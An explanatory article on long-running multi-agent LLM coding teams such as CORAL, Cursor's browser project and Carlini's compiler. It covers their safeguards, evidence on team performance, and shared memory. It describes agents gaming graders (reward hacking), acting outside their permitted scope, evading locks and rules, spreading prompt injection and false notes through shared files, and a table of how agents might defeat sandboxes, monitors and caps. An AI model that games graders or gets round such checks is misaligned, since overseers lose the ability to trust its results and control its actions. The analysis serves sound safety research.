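# Autonomy and safeguards in long-running multi-agent LLM systems

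## What long-running agent teams are and what can go wrong in them

A long-running multi-agent LLM system is a group of large language models (LLMs) that work on one problem for hours, days or weeks with little human direction. Each model, or agent, has tools such as a shell and a file editor, and the agents pass results to one another, usually through files. In 2026, companies and university groups used such teams to write a compiler and a web browser, to speed up low-level code and to search for better solutions to open mathematical problems. People set the goal and the measure of progress and leave much of the rest to the agents. The systems therefore have safeguards that keep the agents' work separate, protect the measure of progress, cap the cost, and restart or stop agents that go wrong.

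### Four agents and one night

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a team of agents can work overnight to make a program run faster. In one experiment, four agents worked on a small program that walks through a tree on a simulated processor. The program initially took 147,734 processor cycles, and the best known result was 1,363.

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own next action. For example, it might read a file, edit a line, run a test and use the result to decide what to do next. Its *context* is everything the model can see at a given step, from its instructions to the last test result. The context has a maximum length, and its contents are lost unless a person or program saves them. A *session* is one continuous run of an agent, including the context it has built up. A supervising program can save, interrupt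 and resume a session.

Each of the four agents has its own *worktree*, a separate working copy of the code repository on its own branch. When one agent rewrites a function, the other three still have the old version. A worktree is not a security boundary, because an agent with a shell can run commands that act outside its own folder. Restricting which files, processes and networks a program can access requires a *sandbox*, an execution environment built for that purpose.

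The four agents learn of each other's work through *shared persistent memory*, which consists of files that they can all read and write and that remain after a session ends. Common coding tools do not provide this by themselves. According to *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both start several agents in parallel on a bounded task, but the team and what it has learned are lost when the session ends. The four agents also run under *asynchronous execution*, so each works at its own pace without waiting for the others, and one may be testing its tenth idea while another is still on its third.

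An agent that judges its version good enough submits it to the *grader*, or *evaluator*, the program or model that scores it. Each submitted solution, together with its score and feedback, is an *attempt*. Here the grader checks that the program still gives correct answers and counts the cycles. *Evaluator separation* keeps the grader's code, data and execution out of reach of the agents it scores. Without it, an agent could improve its result by editing the cycle count, a crude case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

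A *manager* is the program that starts, watches, interrupts, restarts and stops the agents, so no person needs to watch them continuously. It runs *liveness checks*, which test whether a process is still running or responding. It also sends *heartbeat prompts*, which in CORAL are messages that interrupt an agent to make it reflect, consolidate its notes or change direction. In distributed computing, a "heartbeat" is usually a liveness signal. Both the checks and the prompts serve *health management*, the detection and repair of sessions that have crashed, hung, stalled or drifted. A *monitor*, by contrast, is a person, program or model that reads the agents' actions or reasoning to find unwanted conduct.

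### The loop, and one attempt through it

Qu and colleagues specify a task by a description x and an evaluator E. For a candidate solution y, E(x, y) = (s, f), where s is the score and f is feedback, for instance partial scores or a written critique. Mₜ is the shared memory at step t. One step of improvement has four stages:

1. Retrieve: build a working context M̂ₜ from Mₜ.
2. Propose: write a new candidate yₜ₊₁ in the light of x and the retrieved material.
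3. Evaluate: obtain (sₜ₊₁, fₜ₊₁) = E(x, yₜ₊₁).
4. Update: add the new information to the memory, which becomes Mₜ₊₁.

A record from the tree-walking task shows these stages. On 14 March 2026, agent-2 started from an earlier version of the program, whose identifier the record keeps as the "parent" of the new one (retrieve). At each node, the program finds the index of the next node by doubling the current index, adding one, and then adding a direction obtained from a hash calculation. Because the doubling does not depend on the hash, agent-2 moved it earlier so that the processor could do it while the hash was still being calculated. This did not change the number of scarce vector operations (propose). Agent-2 then ran a single command, which made CORAL save the code and run the grader in a separate process under a time limit. The grader returned s = 1,274 cycles and, as f, a line of text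 with the speed-up over the starting program, 115.96 times, and a note that 1,274 beat the best known result (evaluate). CORAL wrote all this to a file that the other three agents could read, and marked it "improved" because the score was better than agent-2's own previous best (update).

An update can include explanations and suggestions as well as scores. Some ten hours later, agent-1 left a note on a change that had brought the program from 1,187 cycles to 1,181. The agent explained why the change worked and why the same change one level further down the tree had made the result worse, and it proposed what to try next. By the end of the experiments, four agents had reached 1,103 cycles.

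Agents in an asynchronous team don't share a single clock, although the notation suggests they do. After agent-2 reads the memory and before its score arrives, three other agents may have written to the memory, and the version agent-2 set out to improve may no longer be the best. The loop still works because every attempt gets its own file and no agent has to build on the latest one, but some work will be out of date by the time it arrives.

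### From fixed search to teams

The four stages also describe older systems, in which a fixed program carried out most of the stages. In *fixed evolutionary search*, that program picks earlier solutions and the model only proposes variations on them. This line of work begins with FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied to open problems in mathematics in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch kept a database of programs in several separate populations. A sampling rule drew two programs from one population, favoring high scores and short code, and put them into a prompt. The model then wrote a new version of one function, and an evaluator ran it within time and memory limits and discarded it if it failed. Periodically, the procedure discarded the worse half of the populations and refilled them from the survivors.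 The search took on the order of a million samples from the model. It found a larger cap set (a set of vectors no three of which sum to zero) in eight dimensions than any previously known.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, evolved whole files with hundreds of lines, where FunSearch had handled ten or twenty. It could spend hours on one evaluation and needed thousands of samples instead of millions. Its controller still closely fits the same four stages. It samples a parent program and "inspirations" from a database and builds a prompt from them, asks the model for an edit, executes the edited program, and adds the result to the database. The model receives what the sampler selects and answers once. FunSearch already ran in parallel, typically with 15 samplers and 150 evaluators, but these workers carried nothing over from one step to the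 next, whereas an agent in CORAL retains what it tried earlier in its session.

By early 2026 models could work on one task long enough to take over more of the research cycle. In March Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, let one agent run for two days on the training code of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut training time by about a tenth on a somewhat larger model. Some critics replied that this was AutoML, the automated tuning of models, which laboratories had done for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods did not have a language model writing arbitrary code and learning from its earlier experiments. He said the next step was many agents working together asynchronously.

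*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how the coding software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once for nearly a week to build a web browser. The agents wrote over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) compared the arrangement of planners, workers and judges to a software team. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents at Anthropic took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions to write a compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Both companies were reporting on their own products, but they were candid about what went wrong, so their accounts are more useful here than most.

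### Five failures

Agents can interfere with each other's work. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini fixed this by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random remainder with the one the agents were writing, which gave each agent different bugs to find. Giving each agent a private copy of the code would not have solved the problem, because their changes must be merged eventually. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) presents evidence that dividing a program into modules helps on hard tasks but can break the code where modules depend on one another.

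An agent can game the grader, the program that checks its work. Carlini says the grader should be close to perfect, because agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. In a mild example, his own compiler produced over 60 kilobytes of code for an early stage of starting Linux that has a 32-kilobyte limit, so it uses an established compiler for that stage. Carlini discloses this and calls it cheating, but a test that checked only whether Linux starts would have passed it. Graders can also contain errors. Qu and colleagues found that a grader they had taken over, for scheduling database transactions, gave points to invalid schedules, and they corrected it.

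A run can use money and time without limit. Costs are easy to predict in a fixed search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study with AlphaEvolve, notes that when each evaluation has a fixed time budget, total evaluation time is proportional to the number of model calls. Autonomous agents decide how long to reason and how many tests to run before they submit anything, so the number of attempts no longer determines the cost. A three-hour run of one CORAL agent on a mathematical task costs about $30 to $60, and four agents cost three to four times as much. Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most took longer. Agents also lack a reliable sense of time. Carlini's agents would spend hours on tests until he gave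 them a quick option that ran a small sample.

A session can crash, stall or drift. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down the loop that kept it going. A crash like that is easy to detect. Drift is harder to detect because the process is still running and doing work, so a liveness check passes. The long-running agents in *SwarmResearch* (2026) first tried a few broad approaches, then settled on a promising one and made smaller and smaller edits to it, because a long history of small refinements made a large rewrite unlikely. At Cursor, Lin still needed periodic fresh starts to counter what he calls drift and tunnel vision.

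Finally, an agent can act outside its permitted scope by opening files, using network connections or altering systems unrelated to its task. Interactive coding tools often guard against this by asking the user before running a risky command, but a team that works overnight cannot stop to ask. CORAL's agents are instructed that they are fully autonomous and should not seek permission, and Carlini's loop also skipped the permission prompts. Without those prompts, the environment has to limit what the agents can do. Carlini advises readers to run his loop in a container, a packaged environment with its own files and processes, and never directly on their own machine.

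| Failure | Usual safeguard | What may defeat it if an agent searches for a way round |
|---|---|---|
| Agents interfere with each other's work | Separate worktrees; a way of claiming tasks that the software enforces | A worktree does not limit which files a shell command can open |
| An agent games the grader | Evaluator separation; tests of the grader itself | An ordinary submission can exploit an error in the grader without any access to its code |
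| A run consumes without limit | Caps on time, turns, memory and spending | A cap on one process may not cover work that the agent starts elsewhere |
| A session crashes, stalls or drifts | Liveness checks, restarts and saved sessions; heartbeat prompts | A heartbeat prompt is only text, and the agent can carry on as before |
| An agent acts outside its permitted scope | A sandbox; a monitor, with a person or program able to stop the agent | A sandbox has whatever openings its configuration leaves, and a monitor sees only what reaches it |

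### Accident and search

The right-hand column matters because a safeguard that is sufficient against accidents may do little against an agent that looks for a way past it. Some rules fail to prevent even accidents. In Cursor's first design, agents were supposed to take a lock before changing a shared task list, but some kept the lock too long or never released it, and some changed the list without taking it. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that they were trying to evade the rule, but it worked only if they followed it. Carlini's agents claimed tasks by writing a file, and the version-control system enforced these claims by making the second claimant choose another task. CORAL relies on agents to obey its instruction not to run version-control commands directly, but it enforces the grader's time limit by ending the process, whether or not the agent has read about the limit.

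An accident hits a gap at random and may never hit it again, but search can keep and reuse any gap that raises the score. In the loop above, if an attempt exploits a gap to raise s, CORAL marks it "improved" and stores it in Mₜ, where three other agents can find it and build on it. This requires no intention to deceive, only a score, many attempts and a memory that keeps what scored well. Qu and colleagues claim only that their hidden grader "reduces opportunities for reward hacking". Their list of execution safeguards covers the grader, the workspaces, the running processes and the time limit on scoring, but the list does not include a sandbox.

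## How decisions are handed to the agents and what that gains

Each pass through the loop of retrieving, proposing, evaluating and updating requires decisions about what to read from earlier work, when to test a draft, when to submit it for scoring, and what to write down afterwards. In a fixed evolutionary search, a program makes all of these decisions, but CORAL leaves most of them to the agents. Its developers credit this autonomy for much of its performance.

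### Three designs

One of CORAL's test tasks is to schedule database transactions so that a batch finishes as early as possible while keeping the order that some of them require. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, treats such a task as a fixed search. A sampling rule picks programs, and the model rewrites marked blocks of code in them but cannot run the result. OpenEvolve then sends every result to the grader, even one that crashes immediately.

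*Evolve Like Coral* (Qu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a CORAL agent, which can read the entire code base and reason about its own failed attempts. The agent can look through the leaderboard, open an earlier attempt and compare it with its own. It can also run a draft, fix it if it crashes, and submit it only when it expects a better score. On the transaction task, agents ran their code locally before 61% of their submissions. CORAL records each attempt automatically, and the agent decides what else to keep, as notes or as *skills* (reusable procedures, sometimes with a script attached).

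With several agents, each makes the same kinds of choices in its own worktree and also decides whether to continue its own line of work or take over another agent's. In CORAL's experiments, all the agents started with the same instructions, and none was in charge.

| Choice | Fixed search | One autonomous agent | Several autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to read | A sampling rule fills the prompt | The agent browses its own attempts and notes | Each agent browses everyone's attempts and notes |
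| When to test | The model cannot run code | The agent tests when it likes | Each agent tests when it likes, in its own worktree |
| When to submit | The program submits every answer | The agent submits when it thinks a draft is ready | Each agent submits at its own pace |
| What to record | The program stores code and scores | CORAL stores the attempt; the agent adds notes and skills | The same, and all the agents can read the result |

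In some designs, the agent controls only part of the loop. The University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents describes AVO, in which an agent carries out what used to be a single variation step. The agent can compare several earlier solutions, consult programming guides, and repeatedly evaluate unfinished versions. AVO worked for seven days on attention kernels, the low-level routines that take up much of a language model's running time. It explored more than 500 directions and committed 40 versions, the best of them up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library. Most of the directions were unproductive, which the agent could find out by running its own tests before committing a version.

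### What the agents are told

At the start of a run, CORAL puts an instruction file in each agent's worktree. The file describes the task, specifies whether a higher or lower score is better, and gives the agent its name. It also includes a rule that the agent is "fully autonomous" and should not ask for permission. Carlini observes that without such a rule, a coding session on a long problem eventually stops and waits for a person.

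Most of the file is less permissive than that phrase suggests. Before writing any code, an agent should read the task, the leaderboard, the best attempts, and the notes and skills that others have left. It should then plan, edit, submit and repeat, trying one idea per submission, favoring speed, and writing down what it learned after every score. The single-agent version leaves out the passages about other agents and says never to stop until the agent has matched or beaten the best score. Heartbeat prompts repeat some of this advice during the run. Agents can change how often these prompts arrive, but they cannot delete the ones that make them reflect and consolidate their notes.

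The agents choose the method within a routine that people wrote. People also choose the task, the grader and the limits on the run.

### One agent against fixed search

CORAL's developers compared a single agent with three search systems on eleven tasks, six in mathematics and five in optimizing computer systems. The search systems were OpenEvolve; ShinkaEvolve, which samples earlier programs based on what has worked so far; and EvoX, which also revises its search strategy as it runs. All four systems used Claude Opus 4.6, with the same starting programs and graders. Each run lasted three hours, and the developers averaged the results of four runs.

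The CORAL agent had the best final score on all eleven tasks, if ties count. It tied with ShinkaEvolve on one geometry problem and with all three systems on the placement of models on graphics processors. The margins vary a good deal:

| Task | Previous best | Best of the three searches | One CORAL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling (higher is better) | 4,348 | 3,984 | 4,566 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.6359 | 2.6320 | 2.6360 |
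| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38088 | 0.38125 | 0.38089 |
| Placement on graphics processors (higher is better) | 26.26 | 26.26 | 26.26 |

The CORAL paper reports ten new records in its abstract but eight on these eleven tasks in its body. The totals agree if the abstract also counts two harder problems that the developers tested separately. However, the published scores put CORAL ahead of the previous best on only six of the eleven tasks, level on four and very slightly behind on one, though unrounded scores might turn a tie or two into a record. The gain on the transaction task is substantial, while the circle-packing record differs from the previous best only in the fourth decimal place.

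CORAL's developers also emphasize efficiency. On the transaction task, 27% of the agent's submissions improved the score, against 16% for the better of the other systems. The agent made 22 submissions, while the other systems made between 25 and 99. This comparison favors the agent, because the agent tests drafts privately and never submits many of its failures, while a fixed search submits everything. Time and money are fairer measures, and the agent also did well on these in at least one case. Qu and colleagues report that on the Erdős problem, which concerns how much two halves of a set of integers must overlap, CORAL took 34 minutes to come within 1% of AlphaEvolve's score, while OpenEvolve took 5.2 hours and cost more than twice as much.

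The experiment shows that the complete system beats the alternatives, but it can't show which of the choices left to the agent matters most. An agent that chooses what to read also gets a shell, a long memory of its session and the chance to debug, so their effects are hard to separate. The developers acknowledge that they could not isolate whether an agent's own inspection of earlier attempts works better than the retrieval built into a fixed search. The agent's reading can also include other people's answers. When the developers allowed web search on the Erdős problem, the agent found the best published solution and improved it in the seventh decimal place.

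### Four agents against one

The clearest gain from a team came on the tree-walking program, a task that Anthropic had used to interview engineers. According to Qu and colleagues, the best score by a person in the two-hour interview was about 1,790 cycles, and Claude Opus 4.5 had later reached 1,363. One CORAL agent reached 1,350 in 4.6 hours, and four agents reached 1,103 in 4.5 hours. The project page lists the starting program at 18,532 cycles and the paper lists it at 147,734, so the four agents' program is either 17 or 134 times as fast as the original. Either way, it needs 18% fewer cycles than the single agent's program.

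Four agents also use more computing than one, so they might do better just because they get more tries. If a single run reaches a target with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent runs reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2, that probability is 59% for four runs, even if the runs share nothing. The developers therefore compared the team with the best of four independent single-agent runs. The team did better on all three tasks they tried: the tree-walking program, transaction scheduling, and a puzzle about packing irregular shapes into a grid. This is the best evidence in the paper that sharing work helps, although three tasks are not many. The comparison also doesn't show how one agent would do if it ran for four times as long.

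The share of submissions that improved the score on the tree-walking task fell from 43% with one agent to 9% with four. The team made more than ten times as many submissions as the single agent (596 against 56), but only a little over twice as many improvements (about 54 against about 24). Some of the fall is unavoidable, because an improvement has to beat the current best, which four agents improve faster than one, and a cycle is harder to save at 1,150 than at 1,400. The share also fell on most of the other tasks where the developers compared one agent with four.

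A three-hour run by a team of four agents costs between $90 and $240, three to four times the price of a single agent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the last few percent of improvement. Cutting 18% of the cycles from a program that will run on thousands of processors would repay the cost many times over, but the case is weaker for a bound that changes only in the fourth decimal place.

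A stronger model may be the better purchase. The developers ran the eleven tasks again with MiniMax M2.5, an open model, and four agents beat one on every task, by between 0.15% and 21%. Yet the four MiniMax agents never beat the single Opus 4.6 agent. They matched it on two tasks and did worse on nine. (The software around the two models also differed, so the model may not account for the whole gap.)

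None of these experiments measures what the safeguards contribute. The developers switched off notes and skills in one test, which left a single agent at 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350, and removed sharing between agents in another. They did not test the system without the separate worktrees or without the hidden grader. Qu and colleagues report, without figures, that agents that don't receive heartbeat prompts fixate on their current line of work and share less of what they have learned.

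### When more agents do not help

Controlled studies of other tasks are much less favorable to teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and nine models. Single agents and teams had the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator (an agent that divides up the work and collects the results) scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for the single agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

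The Minecraft failures came from splitting up work that one agent could do alone. To build a certain kind of wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. The first two added nothing, and the messages between agents used up steps. Financial analysis, by contrast, divides into filings, news and figures that different agents can read at the same time. Software repair fell in between. Teams did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent on a standard set of bug fixes, though with only 20 bugs per test the smaller losses could be noise.

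Kim and colleagues also used a regression to look for a general rule. It estimates the effect of adding agents as 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the accuracy of a single agent on a standardized scale. The effect is zero at *P* ≈ 0.17, or an ordinary accuracy of about 45%. Adding agents should help below that point and hurt above it, because a strong agent leaves few errors for other agents to correct, and coordinating them still adds overhead. However, the 0.236 coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for related results, and Kim and colleagues offer the threshold only as practical guidance.

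*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service, with a simulated customer and a shared token budget for each conversation. The preregistered experiment ran about 7,950 conversations. Across 13 valid combinations of model and subject, the team of agents did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the tokens. However, the team was seriously handicapped, because its planning agent never saw the descriptions of the tools and about three quarters of that agent's orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it, so the result is stronger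 evidence against this particular team than against teams in general.

Yang and Shi also review earlier comparisons at equal cost, in which a single agent was often as good as a team or better. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, but it starts to pick the wrong skill when the library holds too many similar ones.

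These results are compatible with CORAL's, because the tasks differ. A customer-service conversation has one outcome, and a bad contribution spoils it. In CORAL, the grader scores every attempt and the best one counts, so a poor attempt costs money but doesn't lower the best score. A team has to go quite badly wrong to end up worse than its best member. CORAL's results are therefore little evidence about teams that have no reliable grader. CORAL also gives a team more computing than a single agent, whereas Kim and colleagues held the total equal.

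### Free coordination and fixed roles

Large software projects fall in between, because tests can score parts of the work but all the parts must eventually fit together. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several arrangements Cursor tried for its browser project. The first, which used the shared task list and its unreliable locks, resembled CORAL in that all the agents had equal status and chose their own work. Waiting for the locks slowed twenty agents to the pace of one to three. Removing the locks reduced the waiting but did not solve the deeper problem that agents picked small, safe changes and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

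Cursor then introduced roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor carried it out with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change partway through. Cursor next merged planning and execution into one continuously running agent, which started to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare success too early. Lin thinks this happened because the agent had too many duties.

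In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and can appoint subplanners for parts of it, but writes no code. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and sends back a report of its results and doubts. Cursor dropped the judge. It also dropped an integrator that had checked all the work before it was added to the project, because hundreds of workers were waiting for the integrator. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) an hour.

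That is a measure of activity, and Cursor achieved some of it by lowering its standards. When every commit had to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a clean-up before release. It never intended the browser for outside use. Cursor also changed models and kept rewriting its prompts during the project, so the sequence of designs is not a controlled comparison. It has since turned the research into a product, which it offers to paying customers (*Expanding our long-running agents research preview*).

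Carlini kept closer to free coordination. His compiler project had no orchestrator, and agents usually took whatever problem seemed most obvious to do next. But he gave some agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster, criticizing its design and writing documentation. A failing test would not have prompted most of this work. The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build large programs such as PostgreSQL, although the code it produced ran slower than code from an established compiler with all optimizations off. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the programmer Simon Willison reports a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools. Lattner called the result "a competent textbook implementation" and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

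A fixed role is also useful when no test can measure quality. In work on web page design, Anthropic found that a separate evaluator agent was also too generous at first, but that making it skeptical was much easier than making the designing agent critical of its own work. Cursor's experience with its judge suggests the opposite, but Cursor's workers wrote code that either ran or didn't, and a page layout has no such check.

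Fixed roles seem to beat free coordination when the parts of a project depend on one another and some of the necessary work earns no visible credit. In CORAL's tasks, by contrast, one score covers everything, so an agent trying to raise it is also doing what the team needs. Even in larger jobs, a hierarchy doesn't always help. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an orchestrator had only a slight advantage over a team of equals on financial analysis, and the team of equals did better on web research. The CORAL paper lists the similarity of its agents as a limitation and suggests giving them different roles or private information. Nobody has yet compared fixed roles with free coordination on CORAL's tasks.

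## How agents share memory and what spreads through it

CORAL has no messaging system for its agents, so they learn from each other through shared files. These files spread good ideas, but can also spread mistakes, planted instructions and aims that nobody gave the team.

### The store

Each run has a private folder, which holds the grader, and a public folder with attempts, notes and skills.

CORAL names each attempt's file after the hash of its commit, an identifier that the version-control system Git calculates from the commit's contents and history. Besides the score and feedback, the file contains the agent's name, the time, a short description by the agent, and the hash of the parent attempt. The code stays in the repository, and any agent can load it into its own worktree.

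The agents write each note as a text file with a header that gives its author and date, and they sort the notes into subfolders as they like. On the shape-packing puzzle, they kept a folder for what "NEVER worked" so that no agent would try it again. On a database task, agent-4 wrote a skill with a formula for reordering a table's columns, the score it had achieved, and advice to use it as a baseline before trying more advanced methods.

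Each worktree contains symbolic links that make the shared folders appear inside the agent's own workspace. An agent can therefore open another agent's note like one of its own files. Because it opens only the notes that seem useful, the shared store can grow much larger than the agent's context. The links also leave a gap in the agent's isolation.

### From a note to another agent's attempt

Agent-1's note on cutting the tree-walking program from 1,187 cycles to 1,181 is an example of a useful entry. The simulated processor can do 6 vector operations and 12 scalar operations per cycle. A vector operation handles eight numbers at once and a scalar operation handles one. Agent-1's program needed 6,944 vector operations, so it had to take at least 6,944/6 ≈ 1,158 cycles, however the agent arranged them. The 12,544 scalar operations needed only 1,046 cycles, which left some scalar capacity unused.

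Agent-1 had gained its six cycles by replacing 64 vector operations with 512 scalar ones, and it suggested doing the same elsewhere. If an agent converts *k* more groups of this size, the lower limit on the number of cycles becomes

L(k) = max((6,944 − 64k)/6, (12,544 + 512k)/12).

This gives 1,158 for k = 0 and 1,136 for k = 2. For k = 3 it rises to 1,174, because the scalar operations become the bottleneck. The note therefore recommends k = 2.

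Suppose agent-3 reads this note. It finds the 1,181-cycle attempt on the leaderboard, loads that version into its own worktree, converts two groups, tests the result and submits it. CORAL records the new attempt with agent-1's commit as its parent. If agent-3 had instead kept its own program and borrowed only the idea, the parent would be one of agent-3's own commits. Nothing in the attempt file would then connect it with agent-1's note, which matters if the note turns out to be wrong.

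### Writing without locks

Attempt files need no locks because no two agents write to the same one. Different commits have different hashes, so if agent-2 and agent-3 submit at the same moment, CORAL creates two files with different names. An agent that looks at the folder a second too early misses the newest attempt and finds it the next time it looks.

Notes are less safe because agents can overwrite each other's changes. Agents usually give each note a new name, but they may also update existing ones. The consolidation prompt also has them maintain a few common files, such as a list of open questions. Suppose two agents open this list when it has ten entries. Agent-1 adds an eleventh and saves the file. Agent-2, still working from the ten entries it read, adds a different one and saves the whole file, which erases agent-1's entry. Database engineers call this a lost update. Qu and colleagues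 report that they saw no file-level conflicts, but they do not describe how they looked for lost updates, which produce no error message.

*RSIAgent* (2026) describes a design that avoids the problem. Parallel projects start from the same frozen copy of the memory and cannot see each other's work. Afterwards the system applies their updates one at a time, each to the latest version. The disadvantage is that agents learn nothing from each other until the whole batch is done, whereas a CORAL agent can use a discovery minutes after another agent makes it. Neither design prevents two agents from writing separate notes that contradict each other.

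### What sharing gains

When Qu and colleagues switched off notes and skills, the single agent needed 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350 on the tree-walking program. Its scores also fell from 80.2 to 77.3 on the packing puzzle and from 4,566 to 4,444 on transaction scheduling. Since the developers changed only this feature, the comparison supports a causal claim, but it concerns an agent using its own notes and is weak evidence about sharing. Writing a note also makes an agent stop and think about its last result, and the experiment can't separate that benefit from that of reading the note later. The causal evidence for sharing is the comparison in which four cooperating agents beat the best of four independent ones, but that experiment doesn't separate the effect of shared notes from that of shared code.

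The other figures are correlations from the records of ordinary runs. On the tree-walking program, 36% of the team's attempts started from another agent's commit. These attempts improved the best score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced 66% of the new best scores. The 9% includes these attempts, and only about 18 of the other 381, or roughly 5%, improved the score.

The 66% of records with a parent from another agent show that code circulated freely, but not that borrowing causes improvement. A new record has to beat the current best, and the easiest way to do that is to start from the current best. The four agents set 14, 15, 10 and 15 records, so the current best usually belonged to another agent. If every record had built on the previous one and the agents had set records in random order, about three quarters of the records would have had a parent from another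 agent. To show that borrowing is a better strategy, a study would have to compare attempts that started from equally good versions, some the agent's own and some another agent's.

On the packing puzzle, only eight of 67 attempts (12%) had a parent from another agent. Half of those improved the score, against 19% of attempts overall, but that is only four attempts. Agents on this task shared more through writing, and 87% of rounds referred to knowledge from other agents. When a single agent consulted its notes on the tree-walking program, it improved the score 55% of the time, against 43% overall, but this figure also comes from a small sample of about ten attempts.

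An experiment outside CORAL suggests that sharing mainly saves time. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their successes and the rules they drew from them reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each. A single agent with the same kind of memory needed 500 questions to reach that rate. The team also used 500 questions in total, so it learned no more per question, but it could learn from ten questions in each round.

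### False notes and early agreement

A stored lesson can be harmful even if it is true. *Hippo* (2026) gives an example from GitLab, a website for hosting code. The task was to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, and the correct answer was that there were none. The program that wrote the lessons had access to the answer, and it stored the advice to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, which was correct but didn't explain how to check. Three related tasks retrieved the lesson, and the agent failed all eight attempts at each by answering "N/A" although suitable repositories existed. A later version of the system stored a procedure instead (open the user's projects, sort them by stars, check the counts), and all the attempts succeeded. The developers had changed two things about how the system wrote lessons, so the comparison can't show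 which one helped.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily a model accepts what other agents have written in shared memory. Six agents worked for six rounds with a shared store that logged every read and write. The facts were invented, and a separate model then answered questions using only the store. When the store contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the model repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time. This was true of all four model families tested, including Claude Opus 5.

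The rate is so high partly because the model had no other information to rely on. A CORAL agent that reads a false claim about speed can check it by running the code. It is less protected against a false note that an approach is a dead end, because an agent that believes the note won't run the test that would refute it.

Agreement among agents is also weak evidence if they have read each other's notes. Suppose agent 1 writes that an approach is hopeless, and agents 2 and 3 read this and repeat it in their own words. Agent 4 then finds three notes that agree but are all based on one observation. A later summary may present the claim as an established conclusion. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes this loop, in which a faulty rule shapes later work and the next summary of that work contains the rule again. Its remedy is to keep the raw records, write a fresh summary for each task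 and discard it afterward. Errors can still return through the records, since the faulty rule influenced some of the work they describe.

Qu and colleagues checked whether their agents had converged too much. For each pair of agents, they calculated the share of strategy keywords in the titles of the pair's attempts that both agents had used. The average was 0.43 on the tree-walking program and 0.31 on the packing puzzle, which they interpret as diversity. The measure is rough because two agents can describe the same method in different words. All four agents also ended at exactly 1,103 cycles on the tree-walking program. Qu and colleagues say the agents reached this result independently, but in a team that copies code this freely, the four results may be versions of one solution.

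Sharing memory might also help correct errors. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learned to build towers and do other physical tasks by writing notes to themselves. Some performed worse after 30 hours than at the start, and the suspected reason is false beliefs in their notes. One agent had recorded that it must throw the blocks of a tower into place instead of setting them down. Different agents recorded different errors, so the paper suggests that comparing notes might expose them. It has not shown that this works.

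A flaw in the grader can also spread through stored memory. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) used a grader that preferred long answers and gave the answers it favored to a second agent as memory. With an older DeepSeek model, the second agent's answers changed measurably, even when only 20% of the stored answers came from the biased grader. Two stronger models showed no effect, and a bias toward answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The study is small, but it suggests that people who repair a grader during a run should also rescore the old attempts and review the notes about them.

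### Planted instructions and inherited aims

A language model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text, so it can mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction. This is called *prompt injection*. If an agent copies the sentence into a shared note, every agent that opens the note is exposed to it, even after the first agent's session has ended. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists messages, shared stores and shared files as routes for such text. The agents in CORAL's main experiments had no internet access, which removed the most obvious source of injected text.

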